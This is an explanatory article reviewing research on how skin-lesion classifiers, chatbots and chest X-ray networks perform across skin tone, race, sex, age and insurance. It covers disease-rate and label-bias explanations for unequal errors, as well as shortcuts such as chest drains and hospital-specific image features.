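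The team tried to match each lesion on a patient of type V or VI with one of the same diagnosis on a patient of type I or II. They also matched sex, age to within ten years, and date to within three years, because phone cameras had improved over the decade. If no exact match existed, they accepted a similar diagnosis. This gave 208 images of light skin with 49 cancers and 207 of dark skin with 48 cancers. The other 241 images showed types III and IV and were not matched.

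They tested three classifiers: ModelDerm, which was available online; DeepDerm, their reconstruction of a well-known 2017 system; and a network trained on HAM10000. Each used the threshold that suited its original test images. Three dermatologists also judged the photographs, and the team used their majority vote.

| | AUC: light, dark | Miss rate: light, dark | False alarm rate: light, dark |
|---|---|---|---|
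| ModelDerm | 0.64, 0.55 | 59%, 88% | 25%, 11% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61, 0.50 | 31%, 77% | 62%, 32% |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72, 0.57 | 98%, 94% | 1%, 1% |
| Three dermatologists | 0.75, 0.62 | 16%, 60% | 40%, 21% |

DeepDerm was no better than guessing on dark skin. The HAM10000 network classified nearly every image as benign on both light and dark skin, so the tiny gap in its miss rates is not evidence of fairness. It had been trained only on magnified images taken with a dermatoscope, and its threshold did not suit ordinary photographs.

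The classifiers also performed well below their published results on light skin. The HAM10000 network's AUC fell from 0.92 on its own test images to 0.72 on light-skinned Stanford patients, and it was 0.57 on dark-skinned patients. The drop between the two datasets was therefore larger than the gap between light and dark skin, and the same was true of the other two classifiers. A different hospital, camera and mix of lesions can therefore lower performance at least as much as a different skin tone.

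Daneshjou and colleagues then retrained the two networks they had access to, using 60% of the new images for training, 20% to choose the best version and 20% for testing. They repeated this with 20 random splits. DeepDerm's average AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Without the new images, three training methods designed to protect the worst-served groups had not closed DeepDerm's gap, although they had grouped the images by source rather than by skin tone.

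This result suggests that cancers on dark skin are not inherently harder for a network to recognise. It doesn't prove that training on more skin tones was responsible, because retraining also exposed the networks to Stanford's photographs and its mix of diseases. Each test split contained only about ten cancers on dark skin.

### Other explanations for the gap

The matching kept the ratio of cancers to benign lesions the same but not the mix of cancer types, which weakened the comparison. Common types made up 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin, but 16 of the 48 on dark skin. The rest included rare cancers such as Kaposi sarcoma, and the classifiers had been trained on few or no examples of these on any skin.

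When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm no longer did worse on dark skin, with an AUC of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark skin. DeepDerm (0.64 and 0.55) and the HAM10000 network (0.75 and 0.62) still did. ModelDerm was trained on white and Asian patients and the other two mostly on white patients, which might explain the difference, but 16 cancers are too few to be sure.

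ModelDerm still missed more of the common cancers on dark skin (75%) than on light skin (55%), while giving fewer false alarms on dark skin. It ranked lesions equally well in both groups but gave lower scores on dark skin, which AUC does not measure because it depends only on ranking. The dermatologists' results followed the same pattern. Their AUC for common diseases was 0.80 on light skin and 0.81 on dark skin, but they missed 7% of the cancers on light skin and 38% on dark skin.

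A Google study, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, also supports the disease-mix explanation. Its classifier's errors were associated with certain categories of disease but not with demographic factors. Resampling one set of test images to match the mix of diseases in the development data raised accuracy from 71% to 79%.

Poor photographs are a less likely cause of the gap at Stanford, because the three dermatologists rated every image for quality and their ratings did not differ significantly between light and dark skin. A general rating might still not reflect problems with colour balance, and Daneshjou and colleagues mention cameras that record redness poorly on dark skin as a possible reason for the doctors' own errors.

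Those errors affect training because dermatologists labeled many datasets from photographs alone. If the doctors who label a training set miss 60% of the cancers on dark skin, the network learns to classify those cancers as benign. But bad labels can't be the whole explanation. Biopsies confirmed every cancer in HAM10000, and the network trained on it still had the largest gap in AUC of the three.

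### Tests of newer models

The classifiers in the Stanford study are now old, but later tests have often found a gap too. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, found that the average AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) evaluated SkinGPT-4, a model that writes descriptions and diagnoses from skin photographs. Dermatologists reviewed its answers on 300 cases and found them weaker on darker skin.

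The architecture of a successor, SkinGPT-R1, is meant to reduce such differences. In *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025), five dermatologists rated it 3.6 out of 5 on average across 1,000 cases balanced by skin type and other visible traits. This overall score doesn't measure the gap between groups.

People also show their moles to general-purpose chatbots. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The chatbot's sensitivity, specificity and accuracy for melanoma were all significantly lower on skin types III to VI than on the lighter types I and II.

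Frederickson and colleagues got a different result with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. They chose 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone groups in Milk10K and asked the model whether each lesion was malignant, at first giving it only dermatoscope images.

| Skin-tone group | Accuracy | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 63% | 21% | 48% |
| Second darkest | 66% | 17% | 52% |
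| Middle | 53% | 60% | 32% |
| Second lightest | 41% | 63% | 55% |
| Lightest | 55% | 52% | 36% |

In the test by Frederickson and colleagues, the model missed more cancers on light skin. Its miss rates correspond to 30 missed cancers out of 48 in the second-lightest group and 8 out of 48 in the second-darkest, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The researchers still conclude that performance was broadly consistent, because differences in a combined score were not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

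GPT-5.2 also did little better than guessing, with an overall accuracy of 56%. Adding an ordinary close-up photograph of each lesion raised this to 61%. The model did better when it could list three possible diagnoses. It included the right one in about two thirds of cases, and its accuracy again did not decline steadily towards darker skin. These results don't show that newer models have closed the gap found in ChatGPT-4o, because the two studies used different images and divided skin tones differently.

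### Doctors with and without AI advice

Most of these systems are meant to advise a doctor, so a patient's result also depends on how the doctor uses the advice. In a 2024 experiment, Groh and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists, 459 primary-care physicians and other doctors from 39 countries. The doctors saw photographs of 46 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of eight inflammatory-looking diseases, such as eczema, Lyme disease and lichen planus. For each image, a doctor typed up to three diagnoses, then saw an AI suggestion and could ignore it, add it to the list or put it first.

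Without advice, dermatologists included the right disease among their three answers 38% of the time, and primary-care physicians did so 19% of the time. These figures are low partly because the doctors had only one photograph, with no medical history or list of options. Across all doctors, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin (types V and VI) than on light skin (types I to IV).

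The gap was much wider for some diseases. Dermatologists' first answers were 18 to 20 points less accurate on dark skin for eczema, Lyme disease and pityriasis rosea, a scaly rash. They did slightly better on dark skin for lichen planus, the disease that looks more typical there. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin, which suggests that experience matters.

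Groh and colleagues tested two AI systems that give diagnostic advice. The first was a real network with 47% accuracy. They made the second by replacing 65% of the network's wrong answers with right ones, to imitate a future system with 84% accuracy. Each system performed about equally well across skin tones. On the eight main diseases, the real network correctly classified 58% of the images of dark skin and 56% of the images of light skin.

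The real network was equally accurate on light and dark skin. With its help, dermatologists' first answers on those diseases improved from 27% to 36% correct, and primary-care physicians' from 13% to 22%. But its help also widened the primary-care physicians' accuracy gap between light and dark skin by five points. The gap didn't widen significantly among the dermatologists.

Groh and colleagues propose that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so make worse use of a suggestion, but the experiment did not test this directly. A small change to the software, reversing the order of its three buttons, lowered the accuracy of the first answer by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care physicians, more than the average gap between skin tones.

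Other research on doctors has found a similar but less consistent pattern. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of doctors and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in three and no different in two. For some diseases, accuracy was higher on darker skin. One was tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment and can stand out more on dark skin. Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. All 16 studies took place in North America or Europe, so it's unclear whether the differences in accuracy come from a lack of practice with dark skin or from how hard the diseases are to see on it.

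## Missed disease, biased labels and differing disease rates in chest X-rays

Software extracts the labels in the large public collections of chest X-rays from radiologists' reports on the images. These labels have no check comparable to a biopsy, which can confirm what a photograph of a skin lesion shows. If doctors overlook disease more often in some patients than in others, a network trained on these labels can learn to do the same, and a test that uses the same labels may not reveal the error.

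### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public datasets, separately and combined, then compared underdiagnosis rates between groups. They were concerned with triage, where software decides which patients a doctor sees first. A sick patient whom the software classifies as healthy has to wait. The researchers consider this potentially worse than a wrong diagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a doctor, who may correct the error.

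| Dataset | Source | Images | Share from women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 371,858 | 48% |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,648 | 41% |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Bethesda, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 44% |
| Combined | All three | 707,626 | 45% |

Only the MIMIC data included race and type of insurance. About 68% of those images came from White patients, 19% from Black patients and 6% from Hispanic patients. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, accounted for 9% of the images. The study used Medicaid coverage as a rough sign of poverty.

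According to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*, the labelling software made for CheXpert first searches the summary of each report for phrases that radiologists had listed. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label for each of 14 observations. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues treated "uncertain" and "not mentioned" as negative, and labelled an image "no finding" if no disease was positive. A patient whose report mentioned only a possible pneumonia therefore counted as healthy.

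The team trained DenseNet-121, the same design that Larrazabal and colleagues used, five times on each dataset. The networks received only the images, not the patients' sex, race or insurance. The team used the same threshold for all groups, choosing the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it is high only if both are high.

In the MIMIC data, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and those on Medicaid. Patients who belonged to two of these groups at once often had even higher rates, and Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. Rates were also higher for women and younger patients in the CheXpert and combined datasets.

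Some of these groups were rare in the training data, but rarity alone cannot explain the gap between men and women in MIMIC. Women made up 48% of its images, and Larrazabal and colleagues had found that classifiers trained on a balanced set performed well for both sexes. The smallest combined groups in the 2021 study also did not consistently have the worst results.

The NIH data showed the opposite pattern for sex and age, with the highest rates in men and in patients over 80. The estimate for the over-80s came from only 37 usable test images. If the true rate were 30%, a sample of that size could easily give a rate from 15% to 45%. The NIH hospital is also unusual because it admits only patients with illnesses that the institutes are studying. Its dataset used different labelling software and shared only seven disease labels with the other two datasets, so "no finding" meant the absence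 of a different set of diseases.

In the other datasets, the groups with higher rates of underdiagnosis had lower rates of the opposite error, healthy patients classified as sick. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks selectively classified patients in these groups as healthy, since random errors would have raised both rates. They add that this could amplify mistakes doctors already make, citing earlier research in which doctors underdiagnosed chronic lung disease more often in Black patients than in White patients.

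The study's confidence intervals come from five training runs tested on the same patients, so they measure how much the results vary with the random start of training, but not with the choice of test patients. This omission matters little for the gap between men and women, because each group has thousands of test images, but it matters more for small combined groups.

### The objections and the reply

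*Nature Medicine*, which had published the study, printed two letters criticizing it in 2022. In one of them, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the experiment could not show whether the networks were unfair, for three reasons.

The groups differ in age and in how common disease is, so a single threshold would be expected to give them different error rates. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" applies to 7% of White women over 40 and 9% of Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, it applies to 15% of White women, 14% of Asian women and 21% of Black women. The networks' underdiagnosis rates were highest in young patients, who are also more likely to have healthy X-rays.

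Bernhardt and colleagues' second objection is that the test labels were unreliable. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspected that doctors had underdiagnosed some groups, but they split each dataset at random, so any such mistakes in the training labels would also appear in the test labels. If the network learned to underdiagnose from those mistakes, the test labels were too biased to measure how often it did so. Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed to errors by the labelling software, which add noise to every rate.

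Mukherjee, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* that researchers must account for confounding factors, such as age, before attributing a difference in errors to the group itself. A confounding factor differs between groups and affects the error rate in its own right.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray classifiers from nine public networks and 13 findings. Within hospitals, false alarm rates differed significantly by insurance type for 116 of the classifiers. When the team compared only patients of similar age, the difference was significant for 18. People over 60 account for 81% of the X-rays from patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, but 28% of those from Medicaid patients.

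This doesn't settle the 2021 finding on Medicaid, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already excluded Medicare patients from that comparison to avoid the problem. Dividing patients by age also makes the groups smaller, so the gap expected from chance alone rose from 2.0 to 5.4 percentage points, while the typical gap fell only from 8.9 to 6.3.

According to *Diagnosis*, a news item by Lee (2022) in the magazine *The Pathologist*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted in their reply the criticisms about differing disease rates, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to decide which X-rays had no finding. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be addressed before hospitals use such networks.

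Much of the disagreement is about whether the cause of unequal underdiagnosis matters. In the original study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, because a sick patient sent home is harmed either way. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm may be the same, but the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can correct for differing disease rates by reweighting the training data or changing thresholds, whereas biased labels may require doctors to relabel the images.

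### Different disease rates with one threshold

Differing disease rates can produce the pattern the 2021 study found, but not if sick patients look the same in both groups and the network can't tell the groups apart. In that case, a shared threshold gives both groups the same error rates, as in the earlier table of two populations with illness rates of 20% and 5%.

The result changes if the network can recognise the group, as networks can with race in chest X-rays. A network trained to give accurate probabilities will then combine what the image shows with how common "no finding" is in that group:

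log-odds of "no finding" = log-odds of "no finding" in the group + evidence from the image,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Take an image that is equally likely to come from a healthy or a sick patient, so that its evidence is zero. In the MIMIC sample used by Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, "no finding" applied to 29% of X-rays from White patients and 38% of those from Black patients. The network would therefore score this image 0.29 for a White patient and 0.38 for a Black patient. With a threshold of 0.34, it would classify the White patient as sick and the Black patient as healthy.

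The next table applies this rule to all patients. It assumes that the image evidence follows the same two bell curves in both groups, one for healthy and one for sick patients, with averages 1.5 standard deviations apart. The threshold of 0.34 gives roughly the highest F1 score.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with no finding | 29% | 38% |
| Sick patients classified as healthy | 18% | 26% |
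| Healthy patients classified as sick | 28% | 19% |
| Patients classified as healthy who are sick | 38% | 35% |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |

As in the 2021 results, Black patients in the example have more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis, even though the labels are correct and the disease is equally visible in both groups. The inverse relationship between the two errors therefore does not prove that the network amplifies doctors' mistakes.

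The fourth row of the table matches another result from the study. Among patients the networks classified as healthy, the share who were sick was lower for women and younger patients, a different pattern from underdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attributed this to differing disease rates.

The differences in disease rates also fit some of the other gaps. In the MIMIC sample used in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, 33% of women's X-rays and 29% of men's had no finding. By age, the figures were 42% for people under 60 and 25% for older people. In CheXpert, the figures for women and men were nearly equal, at 8.8% and 8.4%. Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues describe the sex gap in CheXpert as slight in *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the 2021 study.

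Glocker and colleagues tested the explanation by resampling the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. The gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear. But resampling the test set can't reveal the full effect of disease rates, because it doesn't change what the network learned in training. In the example above, the error rates would stay the same whatever the share of healthy people in the test set.

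Lotfinia and colleagues' results also suggest that the threshold contributes to the unequal errors. In the MIMIC data, none of their 117 classifiers had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups, but 107 had a significant difference in false alarm rate, typically of 12 percentage points. In CheXpert, none differed significantly in AUC, but 54 differed in false alarm rate, typically by 6 points. For MIMIC patients under 40, the median classifier gave a false alarm on 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays without the finding and 28% of White patients'. It missed the finding in 50% of Hispanic patients' X-rays that showed it and 30% of White patients'.

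The typical difference in AUC in the MIMIC data was 0.060, but a difference had to reach about 0.082 to be distinguished from chance, so a real gap in the ability to recognise disease could have gone undetected. Differences in miss rates between racial groups were not significant at either hospital, perhaps because far fewer X-rays show a given finding than lack it.

Age differences don't fully explain the race gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age at the same hospital, X-rayed from the same direction, the false alarm rate still differed significantly by race in 88 of the 117 classifiers. Their labels came from the same kinds of records as those in the earlier studies, though, so their results can't rule out biased labels.

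### When the records are wrong

Suppose 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B have a disease, and doctors miss it in 20% of group A and 5% of group B. The records then list 800 sick patients in A and 950 in B. A model that matches the records perfectly has a measured error rate of zero in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients whom the records list as sick | 800 | 950 |
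| Model that copies the records: measured underdiagnosis rate | 0% | 0% |
| Model that copies the records: true underdiagnosis rate | 20% | 5% |
| Model that is always right: measured false alarm rate for disease | 17% | 5% |

The last row assumes that each group also has 1,000 healthy people. A model that is always right flags the 200 sick patients in group A whom the doctors missed, but the records list them as healthy, so the test counts them as false alarms. This gives a false alarm rate of 17% in group A (200 of the 1,200 people recorded as healthy), compared with 5% in group B (50 of 1,050). The test therefore makes the perfect model look biased against group A and the harmful model look perfectly fair. Bernhardt and colleagues made this argument in general terms.

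Errors like these in the test labels would make the underdiagnosed group appear to have more false alarms for disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in the groups they suspected doctors of underdiagnosing, so these errors alone wouldn't produce the 2021 results. If doctors did miss more disease in those groups, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one.

Errors in the training labels are harder to separate from differing disease rates, because missed disease lowers the recorded disease rate. Suppose 29% of White patients and 29% of Black patients were truly healthy, and the records were right for White patients. Doctors would only have to miss disease in about one in eight sick Black patients for the records to show no finding in 38% of Black patients. A network trained on those records would learn the same scores as in the earlier example, where all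 the labels were correct. The error rates would also match those in the earlier table if the test labels came from the same records and the missed cases looked like healthy ones.

Missed disease cannot explain all of the real difference between Black and White patients in the MIMIC data. The Black patients were two to five years younger on average, and younger patients are less often ill. The records alone are not enough to determine how much of the difference comes from missed disease.

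### Errors made by the labelling software

The software that extracts labels adds its own errors to the doctors'. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a test in which the CheXpert software had an F1 score of only 0.76 for "no finding". *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset* describes a test of a labeller based partly on CheXpert, using 1,000 reports from Brazil. The labeller identified 99% of the reports without findings, but 30% of the reports it labelled "no finding" contained a finding.

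Labels can be much more accurate when the task is simpler. For *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, three radiologists classified 1,344 X-rays from the NIH dataset as normal or abnormal. Their majority vote agreed with the software's labels 97% of the time.

Random errors by labelling software would affect every group's results about equally. Errors that depend on the group are more serious, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had tested for them. Santomartino and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools*, tested four programs on chest X-ray reports, including CheXpert and ChatGPT-4. Overall accuracy ranged from 82.9% to 94.3%, according to AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*. All four were less accurate for older patients,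 with an average error rate of 15.8% for those over 80, according to EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation*.

This age bias doesn't easily explain the 2021 results, because the software made most of its errors on the oldest patients, while the networks underdiagnosed younger patients most in both the MIMIC and CheXpert data.

### Adding label errors on purpose

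Researchers can measure the effect of biased labels by adding errors to the training labels and testing on the original ones. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* did this for eleven pairings of a dataset with a trait such as sex or age. For each one, the researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy. Depending on the trait, that group was women, people aged 60 or over, non-white people or people with darker skin. The researchers trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then compared their accuracy.

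The harm from mislabelling depended on how easily a network could recognise the group from the image. When the AUC for recognising it was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group's accuracy tended to fall further as the group became easier to recognise, while the other group was mostly unaffected. The exception was sex in the MIMIC data, where results also got significantly worse for men, whose labels were untouched. The researchers suggest that the network learned a separate rule for each sex and so had fewer examples for learning each rule.

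Recognising a patient's group matters because the network can then learn that group's labelling errors. If 25% of a group's sick patients are labelled healthy, the network learns to multiply their true probability of disease by 0.75. An obvious case with a probability of 0.9 gets a score of 0.68, still above a threshold of 0.5. A less obvious case with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.45, and the network misses it.

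If the network can't identify a patient's group, it spreads the effect of the wrong labels across all patients. When half the sick patients belong to the mislabelled group, only 12.5% of all sick patients have the wrong label. The less obvious case then scores 0.53, and the network still flags it, whichever group the patient belongs to.

Spreading the error evenly across both groups reduces the harm to the mislabelled group but makes it harder to detect. If enough labels are wrong, the network misses more disease in both groups and comparing them shows no gap, so equal error rates are not evidence that the labels are accurate.

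All six pairings with an AUC above 0.9 were chest X-rays, and the other five were skin or eye images. The chest datasets were also far larger, with 127,118 and 183,207 images, compared with 420 in the smallest eye dataset. Differences in image type or test precision could therefore explain part of the pattern. But when the researchers varied the share of wrong labels, the order of the datasets stayed mostly the same.

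*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) tested the same idea on mammograms, using a network that classified breast density. The images were grouped by scanner manufacturer, and a network could tell the three manufacturers apart perfectly. Label errors in one group mainly changed how the network represented that group's images. The groups' error rates also changed depending on whether the researchers set the threshold using correct or biased validation labels. A developer with biased labels can therefore add to the problem when choosing the threshold after training.

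### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful data would be labels that don't depend on the original doctors' reports. If several radiologists reread the test images without knowing each patient's race, sex or insurance, researchers could find out how often the records were wrong in each group and measure the network's true error rates. Rereading would still miss disease that radiologists consistently overlook in one group's X-rays, so a second kind of test would be even better.

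CT scans can be used to check chest X-ray labels. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used 940 patients who had an X-ray and a CT scan close together. CT confirmed 698 abnormalities that were visible on the X-rays, in 441 patients. But doctors decide who gets a CT scan, so if they suspect disease less often in some groups, those patients' missed illnesses will be absent from the dataset. The dataset is also too small to compare small groups, such as Hispanic women, disease by disease.

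Researchers could measure the gap between groups using correct test labels, but they would have to retrain the network to find its cause. If correcting the training labels closed the gap, biased labels caused it. If the labels were already correct and the gap closed only after researchers gave each group the same mix of diseases and healthy people in training, differing disease rates caused it. If the gap remained after both changes and the AUC was lower for one group, the disease may be harder to see in that group's X-rays, or the training set may have too few examples of it from that group.

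Published evidence suggests that differing disease rates and a shared threshold can account for much of the 2021 pattern, but no published study has done the retraining that would show how much. Experiments in which researchers added label errors give strong evidence that biased labels cause harm, but it is unknown how many such errors real records contain.

### A model trained without disease labels

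Vision-language models avoid the errors of labelling software by learning directly from X-rays and reports. CheXzero, for example, was trained on MIMIC X-rays paired with their reports, without separate disease labels. To look for pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with one sentence describing a patient who has pneumonia and another describing a patient who does not, and chooses the closer match. The reports still contain the doctors' judgements, so findings the doctors left out can affect what the model learns.

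Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from CheXpert's test set. For the three findings reported in detail, the model's overall accuracy was similar to the radiologists' or better, with an AUC of 0.917 for an enlarged central chest, 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for cloudy areas in the lungs. But for all three, its miss rates differed more than the radiologists' average did between women and men, between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, between Black and White patients, and between Black women and White men.

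The team then tested the model alone on larger datasets. In the MIMIC data, its underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40, as in the 2021 study. The rates for the youngest and oldest women differed by about 20 percentage points. The model was trained on MIMIC data, but the gaps also appeared in datasets from other hospitals.

Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in 39,053 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. The miss rate differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 findings, and between the youngest and oldest adults by more than 20 points for 45. Doctors had labelled these X-rays by hand, so errors by labelling software can't explain the gaps.

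Some of the numbers are less certain than they look. The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules, with a published 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0. But only 102 X-rays showed this finding. If about half came from each sex, the margin of error should be roughly 15 points either way. For one finding, a breathing tube in the neck, the age gap was 100 points, so the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. That can easily happen when one group has only a few cases.

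The comparison with radiologists has the same problem. About 5% of all CheXpert images come from Black patients. If the test set is similar, it has around 36 images of Black patients, 18 of Black women and perhaps six of Black women with fluid around the lungs. The paper nevertheless reports p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶. These appear to come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate observations.

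Differing disease rates could also have contributed to the model's gaps between groups. Yang and colleagues used one threshold for everyone, and found that disease rates in the MIMIC data differed significantly between groups. Radiologists don't apply a fixed numerical threshold, and the study doesn't show whether the model's gaps would still have been larger than the radiologists' with a different threshold.

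Training without disease labels didn't consistently narrow the gaps between groups. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional network trained on labels, whose AUC for "no finding" in the MIMIC data was nearly the same (0.84, compared with 0.85). CheXzero had smaller gaps in the MIMIC data, but the conventional network generally had smaller ones at other hospitals. Adding the patient's sex, race or age to CheXzero's sentences reduced the gaps for some findings but not for pneumonia.

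Yang and colleagues note that they tested mainly one model and only a few radiologists, that image quality varied, and that records of race and other traits may contain errors. Another limit is that the reference labels also came from radiologists looking at X-rays. If radiologists tend to overlook the same signs of disease in Black women, the reference labels would contain the same mistakes that the three readers made. The readers' gap would then look smaller than it is, and any such case that the model found would count as a false alarm.

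## When the model relies on race, hospital or treatment marks in the image

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. X-rays contain many possible shortcuts, such as tubes from earlier treatment, letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and the contrast typical of one make of scanner. A network that relies on a shortcut makes errors on X-rays that show the feature without the disease, or the disease without the feature.

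Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a clear example. Air leaks into the space around the lung, and doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let it out. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who already has a drain. Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax images in a training set show a drain, compared with 5% of the other images. If the drain and the look of the lung are independent sources of evidence,

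odds of pneumothorax = odds judging by the lung alone × (share of pneumothorax images with a drain)/(share of other images with a drain).

A drain multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 16 (80/5), and the absence of one cuts them to about a fifth (20/95). If the lung alone indicates a 50% chance of pneumothorax, the best score on the training data is 0.94 with a drain and 0.17 without one. In an emergency department, where nobody has been treated yet, the right score is 0.5 because the lack of a drain gives no information about pneumothorax.

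Training also favours features that are easy to learn. A drain is a bright tube with sharp edges, while the edge of a collapsed lung can be a faint line. With the usual loss function for yes-or-no labels, an image's influence on the next update is proportional to the difference between its score and its label. Suppose a pneumothorax image that shows a drain has a label of 1 and a score of 0.5. If the score rises to 0.94 once the network has learned to recognise drains, the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.06, and the image has about an eighth of its former influence. The network then learns little more about lungs from images of treated patients.

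### Untreated patients with a collapsed lung

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem in a DenseNet-121 network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found them in 80%.

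The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The overall AUC of 0.87 matched earlier published results and did not show this difference. Pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

The difference in AUC doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because images with drains were also more common and had more accurate labels. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, for both men and women, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

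This kind of shortcut can also make error rates differ between the sexes. Suppose a network misses 10% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 40% of those without, regardless of sex. If 80% of the men with pneumothorax have a drain but only 60% of the women do, the network misses 16% of cases in men and 22% in women. *Slicing Through Bias* tested this explanation by comparing AUC for men and women before and after giving both sexes the same share of drains in the test set. It concludes that unequal numbers of drains probably explain a gap between men and women that earlier studies reported.

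### Hospital marks in pneumonia X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied shortcuts that come from the hospital rather than the treatment. They trained networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept a third set from Indiana for testing. The pneumonia label applied to 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Mount Sinai had many inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labels counted possible pneumonia as positive.

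A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. If a pneumonia network can do the same, training strongly favors using the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the recorded rates alone make the odds of pneumonia about 43 times as high for a Mount Sinai patient as for an NIH patient.

Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH. It had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. AUC measures how often a sick patient is ranked above a healthy one, and in nearly three quarters of these pairs in the mixed set, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861.

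Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in disease rates caused this by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of the patients in every set, but the share of cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai, NIH | AUC on mixed test set | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
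| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

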